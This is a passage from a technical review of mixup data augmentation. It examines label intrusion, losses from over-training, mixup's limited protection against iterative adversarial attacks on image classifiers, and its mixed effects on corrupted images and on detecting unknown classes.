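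The mixed sentences often didn't match their soft labels. One test used TREC, a dataset of questions labelled by the type of answer they ask for. An equal mix of a question asking what the Milky Way is (a description) and one asking when Mercury was discovered (a number) became "What is the name of this planet?", which asks for an entity. Kong and colleagues call this "outside" intrusion, because the new class is neither of the original two. In "inside" intrusion, the mixed sentence clearly belongs to one of the original classes, so the soft label is less wrong. They found both kinds even when one sentence had 90% of the weight.

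The hand inspection produced examples but no count, so Kong and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 100 generated TREC questions to estimate roughly how often intrusion occurred. It became less frequent as one sentence's share of the mix grew. Replacing the mixed labels with hard labels chosen by Llama improved accuracy at every mixing weight they tried.

These sentences are imperfect evidence about ordinary text mixup. Llama has to write a fluent question, which usually asks for one type of answer, so some of the "inside" cases may come from the decoding. A classifier trained with mixup receives only the mixed embedding, which may lie far from that of any real sentence. The "outside" cases are harder to attribute to the decoding, though Llama could also have introduced some of those errors.

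In the same experiments, the benefit of plain mixup depended on the amount of data. With one training example per class, it raised accuracy from 47.7% to 51.6% on questions from Yahoo and from 70.1% to 76.4% on AG News, a set of news articles. With the full training sets of about 5,000 examples, it lowered accuracy from 69.1% to 67.9% on Yahoo and from 90.0% to 89.0% on AG News. The drop on Yahoo is no larger than the spread between runs.

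### When minimizing the mixup loss also minimizes the ordinary loss

Chidambaram and colleagues worked out when the two goals agree. Their failure case has points at 0, 1 and 2, with the outer two in one class and the middle one in the other. They proved that for any fixed limit on how finely a continuous classifier can resolve its inputs, some α makes the best mixup classifier misclassify a training point. As α grows, the average label at the middle point approaches two thirds for the wrong class, which follows from counting pairs as in the temperature example. A small neural network likewise gave the wrong class a probability of 16% at α = 1, 60% at α = 32 and 65% at α = 128. They also constructed datasets of this type on which mixup fails at α = 1.

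Given a finite training set and a sufficiently flexible model, a classifier that minimizes the mixup loss also minimizes the ordinary loss if no training example lies on the straight line between two others, at least one of which has a different label from it. This is because the classifier then assigns every training example its own label with probability 1, and its output is continuous at those points.

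If the condition fails, a classifier can still minimize both losses, but only if its predictions jump at single points. In the temperature example, a blend of the cold and hot examples has zero probability of landing exactly on 1, while the mild example mixed with itself always lands there. A function could therefore predict "mild" at exactly 1 and something else right beside it. Neural networks with the usual rectifier units are continuous, so their predictions can't jump like this.

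The model's flexibility also matters. The four points in the earlier logistic regression example satisfy the condition, but mixup doesn't minimize the ordinary loss on them because the model uses a single slope for every input.

Chidambaram and colleagues showed that mixup can leave a linear classifier's decisions unchanged when the inputs are random Gaussian vectors with far more features than examples. For 100 examples, their bound requires about 4,700 features, and the result then holds with at least 98% probability. On data shaped like two interlocking half-moons, a network with ordinary training separated the classes almost entirely by horizontal position, while the mixup network's boundary followed the curve of the moons. Depending on the data, mixup can cause a model to misclassify training points, leave its decisions unchanged or give it a better boundary.

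### Training for too long

These theorems describe the end point of training, which practitioners rarely reach. In *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied what happens on the way there. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers) for up to 1,600 epochs, or passes through the training data, which is much longer than usual.

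On CIFAR-10 without other data augmentation, the test error of a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained with Mixup fell until about epoch 200 and then rose. Mixup still outperformed ordinary training for the first 400 epochs, but the error of the ordinarily trained network kept falling slowly. With less training data, the error under Mixup began to rise sooner. Random crops and flips delayed the rise a great deal, but it still occurred in runs of up to 7,000 epochs on 10% of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The contrast with ordinary training was less clear on the full SVHN dataset, where long ordinary training also hurt performance.

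Liu and colleagues attribute the U to label noise that mixing creates. Let $f_j(x)$ be the true probability of class $j$ for an input $x$. If one draws a class from the mixed label and another from the true probabilities at the blend $\tilde{x}$, the chance that they differ is at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\max_j \big|f_j(\tilde{x}) - [\lambda f_j(x) + (1-\lambda) f_j(x')]\big|.$$

This is zero only if the true probabilities at the blend match the straight line between the two examples, and the mismatch causes the noise. The mismatch is also why mixup can move a regression away from the curve $y = x^2$. An equal blend of the points at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ has input 0 and label 1, but the correct label is 0.

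Their explanation is that a network learns the regular pattern first and the errors later. They analyzed a simpler model with fixed features and squared error, in which training moves the parameters toward the correct values plus an offset caused by the wrong labels. Suppose one parameter starts at 0 and its correct value is 1. If training moves it toward 1.2, it passes 1 on the way, so its error falls and then rises, tracing a U. If training moves it toward 0.8, its error only falls. The theorem shows that an upper limit on the test error falls and then rises, not that the test error itself does, so the analysis shows how a U can arise without proving that it must.

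The better evidence is that the decline didn't occur when Liu and colleagues switched from mixup to ordinary training at a suitable epoch. The gradient of the loss also dropped to almost zero immediately after the switch, which means the network already fitted the real examples and late mixup training was fitting only the blended ones.

The decline also depended on the test set. With longer training, accuracy fell on the CIFAR-10 test set and on two newer collections of similar photographs, but it kept rising on images with heavy Gaussian noise. Testing only on noisy images would have hidden the decline, just as averaging over classes can hide harm to individual classes.

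A model that learns classes in sequence can forget the earlier ones, and a common remedy is to keep a few old examples and replay them alongside the new ones. *GradMix* (2025) shows that adding mixup can make the forgetting worse. This happens when a training step on a mixed example lowers the loss on the old classes less than a step on the unmixed example would.

### The reply: high dimensions and tuning

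Defenders of mixup answer that intrusion is rare in high-dimensional data and that users can tune α and the length of training. On a one-dimensional temperature scale, the line from cold to hot has to pass through mild. But a CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and a straight line between two such images will almost never pass through a third.

Chidambaram and colleagues, who proved the failure case, also provide the best support for this view. They trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with α = 1,024, so that nearly every input was an even blend. Its accuracy on the original training images was within one percentage point of that achieved by ordinary training. Using a fifth of each dataset, they also measured the distance from blends to the nearest real image of a class not in the blend. The smallest distances were 11.4 on MNIST, 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100, which they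 considered more than enough for a deep network to fit both the blend and the real image. These results are evidence against the 2018 paper's suggestion that intrusion explains poor results at high α on these datasets.

*Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) reports a similar measurement for the embeddings of a network trained on CIFAR-100. The average squared distance from a blended embedding to the nearest example of a class not in the blend was between 0.45 and 0.47 for five mixing methods. The paper suggests that real data fill only a tiny part of the embedding space, so most blends land in empty regions. However, an average is weaker evidence than a minimum, because it can be high even when a few blends land very close to examples of another class.

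The reply is a good argument against intrusion in the strict sense, at least for images. It doesn't rule out label noise, because Liu and colleagues found the U-shaped curve on the same CIFAR datasets where blends stay far from other classes. The sentences from *inversedMixup* also suggest that high dimension alone doesn't prevent intrusion, since BERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions, but this evidence is less direct because it depends on decoding.

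There is good evidence that mixup's effects depend on training length. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, switched mixup off at different points of a 200-epoch schedule on CIFAR-10. With the usual augmentation and weight decay, all four networks they tried had higher test accuracy when mixup stopped at epoch 150 than when it was used throughout. For each epoch, Liu and colleagues' curves show the model with the lowest training loss so far. A user who instead kept the model with the best validation accuracy would avoid most of the decline.

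But Zou and colleagues' results also count against the single-mechanism view. They drew separate mixing weights for the image and the label, both between 0.5 and 1, and mixup still outperformed ordinary training. The larger image still got the larger share of the label, but the label no longer changed linearly with the image. They attribute the gain to mixup helping a network learn rare features. If most cows in the training set are brown, ordinary training may memorize incidental details of the few black ones. Blending black cows with brown ones lets the common feature speed up learning of the rare one. In their mathematical model, ordinary training has a test error proportional to the share of examples with rare features, and mixup brings it close to zero. By this account, a dataset without rare features would offer no gain of this kind.

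Tuning also requires suitable validation data. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* tests this on a reward model, which predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The model was trained on comparisons about helpfulness and tested on comparisons about harmlessness. With ordinary training, its error rate was 49.0%, barely better than guessing. Mixup reduced it to 46.1% with settings chosen on helpfulness data, and to 40.0% with settings chosen on separate harmlessness data. Most of the benefit therefore depended on having labeled examples from the new task. The experiment also chose settings separately for error and for calibration, but a user who needs both has to find one setting that works for both.

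## Does mixup protect against adversarial attacks?

Mixup by itself makes a network harder to fool with a single-step attack but gives almost no protection against an iterative one. The first experiment on the question showed both results. Mixup is more useful inside adversarial training, a defense that generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. There it mostly restores accuracy on unaltered images, and any gain in robustness is small.

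### The 2017 ImageNet experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet, two with ordinary training and one with mixup. They used two attacks, FGSM and an iterative version that takes ten equal steps, and allowed each pixel to change by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255. They ran white-box attacks on the mixup network and one ordinary network. For the black-box tests, they used one ordinary network to generate adversarial images, then tested the other ordinary network and the mixup network on them.

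The table gives the error rates in percent. An image counts towards top-1 error if the model's first choice is wrong, and towards top-5 error if the right class is not among its five best guesses.

| Attack | Ordinary, top-1 | Mixup, top-1 | Ordinary, top-5 | Mixup, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, one step | 90.7 | 75.2 | 63.1 | 49.1 |
| White-box, ten steps | 99.9 | 99.6 | 93.4 | 95.8 |
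| Black-box, one step | 57.0 | 46.0 | 24.8 | 17.4 |
| Black-box, ten steps | 57.3 | 40.9 | 18.1 | 11.8 |

Mixup offers little protection against a ten-step white-box attack, despite its gain against single-step FGSM. Zhang and colleagues described the mixup network as 2.7 times more robust to white-box FGSM because its accuracy was 24.8%, compared with 9.3% for the ordinary network. Under the ten-step attack, the accuracies were 0.4% and 0.1%. The same calculation would make the mixup network four times more robust, but such ratios mean little when both networks fail almost completely. By top-5 error, the mixup network did slightly worse than the ordinary one under this attack, and the 2017 paper acknowledges that neither is robust to it.

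The black-box gain, however, grew from 11.0 to 16.4 points. But the attacker's network had the same architecture and kind of training as the ordinary target, so its adversarial images were probably more effective against that target than against the mixup network. *AugRmixAT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports a CIFAR-100 test that avoids this problem because the adversarial images came from an adversarially trained network. The mixup network classified 68.0% of them correctly and the ordinary network 62.4%. Since the mixup network was also 2.4 points more accurate on unaltered images, robustness accounted for only about three points of its lead.

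### How a flat model can still be fooled

A small example shows how FGSM can miss a nearby adversarial example when the loss surface curves. Suppose an image has two pixels and an attacker can shift each by at most 1. Call the shifts $u$ and $v$, and let the model answer correctly whenever the score

$$s = 1 + 0.5u + 0.1v + 2uv$$

is positive. At the original image the score is 1 and its slopes are only 0.5 and 0.1. If the score were linear, the worst possible shift would lower it to 0.4, and the model would be safe.

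FGSM lowers both pixels by 1. Because of the last term, the score rises to 2.4, so the attack fails and the model looks robust. An iterative attack with five steps of 0.2 also lowers both pixels in its first step. The slope for the second pixel has then changed sign, so the attack raises that pixel in the remaining steps while it keeps lowering the first. It ends at $u = -1$ and $v = 0.6$, where the score is −0.64 and the model is wrong.

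Reducing gradients near the training images, as mixup tends to do, is therefore not enough for robustness. The second-order expansion of the mixup loss has no general penalty on curvature, so it gives no reason to expect mixup to remove terms like $2uv$.

An iterative attack with too few steps can also make a model look more robust than it is. In *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019) attacked a small residual network trained with manifold mixup on SVHN. Its accuracy was 27.5% after seven steps of PGD but only 6.0% after 20. Small steps also limit an attack. One of the *AugRmixAT* tests used ten steps of 0.003, which can move a pixel by at most 0.030, just short of the permitted 0.031, and only if every step goes in the same direction.

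### Mixup alone under iterative attacks

Zhang, Deng and colleagues illustrated their 2020 theory with an FGSM test on SVHN. They trained two wide residual networks, one with mixup and one without. They drew the mixing weight from a Beta(5, 0.5) distribution, which gives the first image 91% of the blend on average. When they attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images, the mixup network was more accurate. They did not test an iterative attack, so the experiment could not show whether the gain would hold against one.

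Lamb and colleagues had already run both kinds of attack on SVHN and CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel. Liu, Shen and colleagues later ran both on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a nearly identical limit. The table shows all results converted to accuracy under attack, in percent.

| Test | FGSM, ordinary | FGSM, mixup | 20-step PGD, ordinary | 20-step PGD, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide network (Lamb and colleagues) | 43.1 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
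| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (Lamb and colleagues) | 21.9 | 61.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| SVHN, wide network (Lamb and colleagues) | 60.6 | 73.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 (Lamb and colleagues) | 49.3 | 68.1 | 1.4 | under 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, wide network (Liu, Shen and colleagues) | 56.3 | 65.7 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100, wide network (Liu, Shen and colleagues) | 24.3 | 40.2 | 0.6 | under 0.1 |

Mixup raised accuracy under FGSM in all six comparisons, by 9 to 40 points. Under 20 steps of PGD, no mixup network exceeded 3% accuracy, and mixup was ahead in three comparisons and behind in three. A large gain under FGSM did not imply robustness to PGD, since the network that gained most, the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, still lost almost all its accuracy under PGD.

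A mixup network may classify a few attacked images correctly only because the attack was weak. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, attacked mixup-trained ResNet-50 networks with 200 steps of PGD at 8/255. Under an untargeted attack, which can aim for any wrong class, accuracy was 3.1% on CIFAR-10 and 5.2% on CIFAR-100. Under a targeted attack, which must reach one particular wrong class, accuracy was at most 1% on both. Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted success, so a better search would have brought untargeted accuracy down to 1% or less.

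In tests by Liu, Shen and colleagues, CutMix lowered accuracy even under FGSM, a single-step attack, from 56.3% to 41.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.3% to 19.7% on CIFAR-100. Results for plain mixup therefore can't be assumed to hold for its variants.

### How large an attack the bound covers

The theorem relating the mixup loss to the loss under attack concerns the worst case within a certain distance of each training image. It therefore covers iterative attacks that stay within that distance, however many steps they take, provided the second-order approximation holds. Zhang, Deng and colleagues left larger, multi-step attacks to future work.

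By a rough calculation, 8/255 is a large attack for this guarantee to cover. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. A typical CIFAR image has a length of about 14 after the average image is subtracted. At α = 1, the guaranteed distance is one third of this length times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the image. To cover the attack, the cosine would have to be at least 0.38, far above the minimum of 0.061 in Zhang, Deng and colleagues' small test network.

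A model can have a low loss and still make many errors, so mixup's failures under PGD don't contradict the mathematical guarantee. They show that the guarantee is too weak to ensure robustness at the attack sizes researchers normally test.

### Mixup Inference

Mixup Inference extends the mixing to test time. It blends each incoming image with a clean image and classifies the blend, repeats this 30 times in these experiments, and averages the predictions. If the incoming image makes up 60% of each blend, an adversarial change of 8/255 shrinks to 4.8/255. The attacker also designed the change for one specific image, but the model sees it in a different blend each time. In the main version of the method, the clean images come from classes other than the one the model predicts for the incoming image.

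Pang and colleagues first tested mixing at test time against an attacker who ignores the mixing and attacks the bare network. Under 200 steps of PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it raised the mixup network's accuracy from 3.1% to 18.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 93.8% to 83.9%. An ordinarily trained network reached only 6.1% with the same mixing, so most of the gain depended on mixup during training. Randomly cropping and resizing the incoming images worked better than mixing, giving the same mixup network 28.3% with nearly the same accuracy on clean images. A more elaborate version of mixing, which adds images from other classes only when it detects a likely attack, reached 30.7%.

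Test-time mixing looked stronger on a network trained adversarially with mixup, where it raised accuracy under the same attack from 42.5% to 63.3%. When the network was trained adversarially without mixup, accuracy with test-time mixing was 55.1%.

These gains mostly disappear when the attacker properly accounts for the mixing. Pang and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that computed an adversarial change for each of several blends and then averaged the changes. This is a weak strategy because averaging several poor attacks usually produces another poor attack. A stronger attack averages the gradients over the blends at every step. With 50 steps at 8/255, it reduced the accuracy of the strongest defended network to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without Mixup Inference. The 21-point gain shrinks to 1.4 points, and Mixup Inference still lowers accuracy on clean images by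 5.5 points.

### Interpolated Adversarial Training

Adversarial training gives a network real resistance to iterative attacks but makes it less accurate on clean images. Interpolated Adversarial Training adds mixup to reduce this drop in accuracy. At each training step, it computes the mixup loss on a batch of clean images, makes an adversarial version of each image with seven steps of PGD, and computes the mixup loss on the adversarial batch. It then trains the network on the average of the two losses.

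Lamb and colleagues compared this with adversarial training on the same combination of clean and adversarial images but without blending, so their comparison shows how the method performs without mixup. The table gives percent accuracy on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Test | Clean, without mixup | Clean, with mixup | Attacked, without mixup | Attacked, with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
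| CIFAR-10, wide network | 87.7 | 93.6 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.9 | 89.9 | 39.0 | 38.4 |
| SVHN, wide network | 93.9 | 96.5 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 45.6 | 45.4 |

Mixup improved clean accuracy in every case, by between 1.6 and 5.9 points. It did not improve robustness, and on the wide SVHN network it lowered accuracy under attack by 4.9 points. Manifold mixup avoided that loss, with 47.2% accuracy under attack. Lamb and colleagues also varied the size of the attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Mixup improved the network's accuracy against changes of 1/255 and 2/255 but reduced it at 10/255, from 25.3% to 21.5%.

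They also extended the theorem about mixup's loss to this method. Under similar conditions, a low mixup loss on the adversarial images bounds the loss after a small further change to those images. Adversarial training protects against the large part of the total change, and mixup adds a margin whose size again depends on the angle between the gradient and the image.

Because mixup can make short attacks look weak, it matters how many steps a test uses. Three groups tested their own versions of Interpolated Adversarial Training with longer attacks:

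- Lamb and colleagues' ResNet-18 fell from 55.8% accuracy with ten steps to 54.4% with 1,000 steps, at the smaller limit of 5/255. The network without mixup fell by 0.4 points.
- Pang and colleagues' ResNet-50 fell from 46.7% with ten steps to 42.5% with 200.
- The wide network in *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) fell from 45.0% with ten steps to 36.4% with 1,000. A rival method that adapts the attack size to each training image fell only from 48.5% to 46.5%.

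The networks and settings differ, so these figures don't give one estimate of the loss, but they show that a ten-step test can overstate the method's robustness by several points. Liu, Shen and colleagues reported a more favorable result on CIFAR-10, with 53.5% under 20 steps of PGD compared with 51.1% for standard adversarial training. But their standard version trained only on adversarial images, so mixup was not the only difference between the two. The network with mixup also scored 86.6% under FGSM, which takes one step. This was 33 points above its PGD result, so mixup again brought far more resistance to one step than to twenty.

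### Mixup and CutMix as augmentation for adversarial training

Another approach uses mixup as ordinary data augmentation within adversarial training to increase robustness itself. Early attempts failed, partly because adversarially trained networks overfit, meaning that after a certain point, further training lowers their accuracy on attacked test images. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) found that mixup, CutMix and a method that blanks out part of the image can help when combined with weight averaging. This technique keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses the averaged network for testing. Augmentation delays overfitting, so the average includes more good networks.

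The tests used AutoAttack, a demanding, standard set of four attacks that includes two improved forms of PGD and one attack that needs no gradients. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of 8/255, the augmentation recipe raised the best accuracy achieved without extra training images from 57.20% to 60.07%. This gain is for the whole recipe, so it isn't clear how much mixup contributed.

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier version of this work, reports that weight averaging raised the robust accuracy of networks trained with mixup by up to 5.79 points, but this gain comes from averaging, not mixup. The same wide network reached 54.44% with averaging and only padding and cropping as augmentation, so most of the robustness remains without mixup. With or without averaging, mixup worked better at smaller values of α, which blend most images only lightly.

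*What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) found that, without weight averaging, simply adding mixup or CutMix did not make adversarial training more robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Mixing the clean images gave more robustness than mixing the adversarial ones but lowered clean accuracy. The paper suggests this is because adversarially trained networks rely mainly on coarse patterns in an image, while mixup and CutMix encourage attention to fine detail.

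Methods that combine mixing with other techniques often show larger gains, but it is hard to attribute these to mixing. *AugRmixAT* applies mixup, CutMix or one of two other mixing methods at random, adds adversarial examples and conventional augmentation, and penalizes the network for giving different predictions on different versions of the same blend. Its most robust setting reached 57.5% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, 6.4 points above standard adversarial training. *Puzzle Mix* (2020), a variant designed to keep the most informative parts of both images, did better than other mixing methods under PGD at 4/255 on CIFAR-100, but its training for that test included adversarial changes with a probability of 10%. On Tiny ImageNet, adding adversarial changes at this rate reduced the error under FGSM from 92.7% to 86.1%, so a small amount of adversarial training can have a noticeable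 effect by itself.

### Evaluations from 2026

Some new work still measures robustness with a single-step attack. *$S^{2}$-FracMix* (June 2026), which presents another variant that mixes according to image content, reports an FGSM error of 72.5% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, compared with 88.2% for CutMix and 75.7% for the best competing method. Earlier gains under FGSM vanished under PGD, so these differences are not evidence that the new method withstands stronger attacks.

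*Confidently Wrong* (November 2026) provides a stronger test, though its main subject is privacy. It examines mixup as a defense against model inversion, in which an attacker uses a trained model to reconstruct images resembling its training data, such as people's faces. The researchers also compared mixup networks with ordinary ones under AutoAttack. When each pixel could change by at most 0.0005, the mixup networks were 8.7 to 11.8 points less accurate. Mixup therefore reduced robustness, but by much less than another privacy defense, which lost 70.7 to 94.5 points at the same limit. At a limit of 0.0025, even the ordinary networks had low accuracy.

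If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.0005 is about one sixtieth of the usual 8/255. The theory favors mixup most for changes this small, but it doesn't imply that a mixup network will do better than an ordinary one. For a small change, an attack succeeds roughly when the slope times the distance exceeds the gap between the scores of the two leading classes. Mixup tends to reduce the slope, but it also reduces the gap by lowering confidence, and the network becomes easier to fool if the gap shrinks by a larger proportion. This may explain the 2026 result, although the experiment did not test it. The most recent evidence from a strong attack suggests that mixup alone reduces robustness, even against very small perturbations.

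## Does mixup help when the data change?

Mixup usually improves accuracy on blurred, noisy or redrawn images of classes the model was trained on. It tends to make images from unknown classes harder to detect, and on its own it does not consistently help groups that are rare or absent in the training data. Papers often report all three tests as "out-of-distribution robustness", so readers can mistake success on one for success on the others.

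### Corrupted and restyled images

In *RegMixup*, Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on unmixed images, on mixup's blends, or on both, which is their RegMixup method. Their corrupted test sets contain images with 15 synthetic distortions, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. Other test sets contain newly collected photographs, artistic renditions or sketches of the same classes. The table gives accuracy in percent for a wide residual network on CIFAR and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

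| Test images | Ordinary | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 96.1 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 76.6 | 81.7 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1, new photographs | 90.7 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10.2, new photographs | 84.8 | 86.6 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-100, original | 81.6 | 82.6 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 52.5 | 57.0 | 59.4 |
| ImageNet, original | 76.6 | 77.2 | 77.7 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 36.4 | 39.1 | 39.8 |
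| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.7 | 26.3 | 27.0 |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs | 64.5 | 64.6 | 65.7 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to be hard | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

Mixup beat ordinary training on every test set, but part of each gain arises because mixup also raised accuracy on the original images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 it was 5.1 points ahead, compared with 0.9 points on the original images, which leaves about 4.2 points of extra resistance to corruption. The same subtraction leaves 3.4 points on corrupted CIFAR-100, 2.1 on artistic renditions and 1.1 on sketches.

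Mixup's advantage often disappears on newly collected photographs. Its lead was smaller on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 than on the original test images, though it grew by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10.2. Results were slightly better for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, where mixup led by 0.9 points on the original images and by 1.3 to 1.5 points on the two new collections. Mixup clearly helps with distorted and redrawn images, but there is much less evidence that it helps with the milder differences between collections of photographs.

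An earlier test also points to resistance to noise. Thulasidasan and colleagues added increasingly strong random noise to images from STL-10, a dataset with ten classes. Their mixup network lost accuracy more slowly than one trained without mixup.

These results don't hold for CutMix. In Pinto and colleagues' experiments, CutMix was slightly more accurate than ordinary training on the original CIFAR images but 4.5 to 5.9 points less accurate on the corrupted ones, with both networks and both datasets. This contrasts with Yun and colleagues' 2019 claim for CutMix.

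A high score on synthetic corruptions can also overstate how well a method copes with other changes. AugMix, which trains on randomly altered versions of each image, reached 90.0% on corrupted CIFAR-10, far ahead of RegMixup, but did worse than RegMixup on both new CIFAR-10 collections and all four shifted versions of ImageNet. Pinto and colleagues suggest that AugMix does well on synthetic shifts because its alterations are synthetic too.

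### Images from unknown classes

Out-of-distribution detection usually rejects every input whose uncertainty is above a set limit. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well this can work. It equals the probability that a random unknown image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random known one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

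The table shows AUROC in percent for the same networks.

| Known classes | Unknown images | Ordinary | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.6 | 83.2 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 96.0 | 87.5 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.4 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.1 | 78.4 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.7 | 78.7 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 81.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
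| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.1 |

Mixup did worse than ordinary training in all seven tests. In six more tests with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR, it did worse in five and better by a quarter of a point in the sixth. An unsuitable uncertainty score probably doesn't explain these results, because Pinto and colleagues picked the score that worked best for each method.

They argue that mixup makes known and unknown images harder to tell apart because it raises the network's uncertainty on both. A mixup network almost never trains on an unmixed image with a hard label, so it learns to spread its probability over several classes for nearly every image. The uncertainty scores for known and unknown images then overlap more. To check this, they took 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes and made 20 blends of each pair, ranging from one image to the other. The ordinary network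 was confident on almost all the blends, while the mixup network was uncertain on almost all of them, even those close to the original images.

The claim about training data is true only in a strict sense. The mixup networks on CIFAR used α = 0.3, at which about 28% of blends take at least 99% from one image and are practically unmixed. The temperatures fitted to the networks give better support. On CIFAR-10, the two mixup networks needed temperatures of 0.73 and 0.82, so they were underconfident on known classes, and mixup lowered AUROC by 4.6 points on average. On CIFAR-100, the temperatures were 1.09 and 1.21, so the networks were still somewhat overconfident, and AUROC fell by 2.0 points on average. Separation worsened more where mixup had lowered confidence further, but it also worsened where the networks were not underconfident.

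### Low confidence without good separation

Two other studies seem to contradict this result. Thulasidasan and colleagues concluded in 2019 that mixup makes networks less overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. In November 2026, *Confidently Wrong* reported that a face-recognition network trained with mixup rejects more strangers. But a model can be less confident on unknown images and still be worse at telling them from known ones. Suppose two models give these confidences to three known and three unknown images:

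| Model | Known images | Unknown images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 | 0.94, 0.90, 0.80 |
| B | 0.70, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 |

Model A distinguishes known from unknown images better than model B, even though model B's lower confidence on unknown images makes it look safer. A threshold of 0.945 separates the two sets perfectly for model A, so its AUROC is 100%. For model B, the known image has the higher confidence in only six of the nine possible pairs, so its AUROC is 67%. Model B's average confidence on unknown images is 0.50, compared with 0.88 for model A, and it never accepts more of them than model A does at the same threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, model A accepts two unknown images and model B accepts none, but model B also rejects every known image.

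*Confidently Wrong* trained face-recognition networks to recognize 530 people from one dataset and 1,000 from another, then showed them faces of other people. Mixup lowered average confidence on these strangers from 0.42 to 0.27 for the first dataset and from 0.45 to 0.41 for the second, and networks trained with it rejected more strangers at a range of fixed thresholds. A system that has to use a preset threshold would therefore let fewer strangers in. The figures don't include how many enrolled people the same threshold turns away, so they don't show whether mixup separates strangers from enrolled people any better.

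In the study's other networks, average confidence on unfamiliar inputs was only loosely connected to AUROC. One privacy defense raised that confidence from 0.42 to 0.60, yet its AUROC was 94.5%, slightly above the ordinary network's 93.4%. Another raised it to 0.90 and still had an AUROC of 93.7%.

The 2019 result is harder to reconcile because it includes AUROC. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a VGG-16, an older image network, on STL-10 and tested it on ImageNet classes it had never seen and on random noise. Mixup raised AUROC from 80.6% to 83.3% on the unseen classes and from 73.3% to 95.9% on the noise. After temperature scaling, the ordinary network was less confident than the mixup network on the unseen classes, but it separated them poorly from the classes it was trained on, with an AUROC of only 56.2%.

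Mixup can therefore improve separation in some settings. The gain is large on noise, but noise looks nothing like a photograph, and the gain on real images comes from a single network and dataset. Pinto and colleagues averaged five runs in each of 13 tests and found a loss in 12 of them. Plain mixup is more likely to hurt than help the detection of real images from unknown classes.

### Adding mixup to the ordinary loss

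RegMixup repairs most of this damage with a small change. For each training image $x_i$, it adds the mixup loss to the ordinary loss:

$$\ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \eta\,\ell(f(\tilde{x}), \tilde{y})$$

The weight $\eta$ was 1 in the main experiments, so the unmixed image and the blend counted equally. Training took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 1.2 times for mixup.

RegMixup can use much stronger blending than plain mixup because it also trains on unmixed images. When Pinto and colleagues raised α from 0.1 to 20 in plain mixup, a ResNet-50's validation accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.1% to 71.5%. RegMixup worked best at α = 10 on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 and α = 20 on CIFAR-10. At α = 20, nearly every blend contains at least a quarter of each image. These blends look unlike anything in the training set, and the network learns to split its probability between two classes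 when given one. The blends stand in for unfamiliar images, while training on unmixed images makes the network confident on familiar ones.

In the test with blends running from one image to another, the RegMixup network was confident near both ends and uncertain in between. It beat both ordinary training and mixup in all 13 detection tests, and it had the highest accuracy of the three on every shifted test set. Since RegMixup did better than mixup while hardly training on lightly mixed images, these results count against the idea that mixup's benefits under distribution shift come from gradual, linear change around each training example.

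Mixup's effect on calibration under distribution shift depends on whether temperature scaling is also applied. Pinto and colleagues measured calibration on 12 combinations of network and shifted test set, including four for ImageNet, using a version of ECE whose bins adapt to where the predictions fall. Without temperature scaling, mixup had a lower error than ordinary training in 11 of the 12. After they fitted a temperature to each network on unshifted data, mixup had a lower error in only six. RegMixup still had a lower error than ordinary training in 11 of the 12 after scaling.

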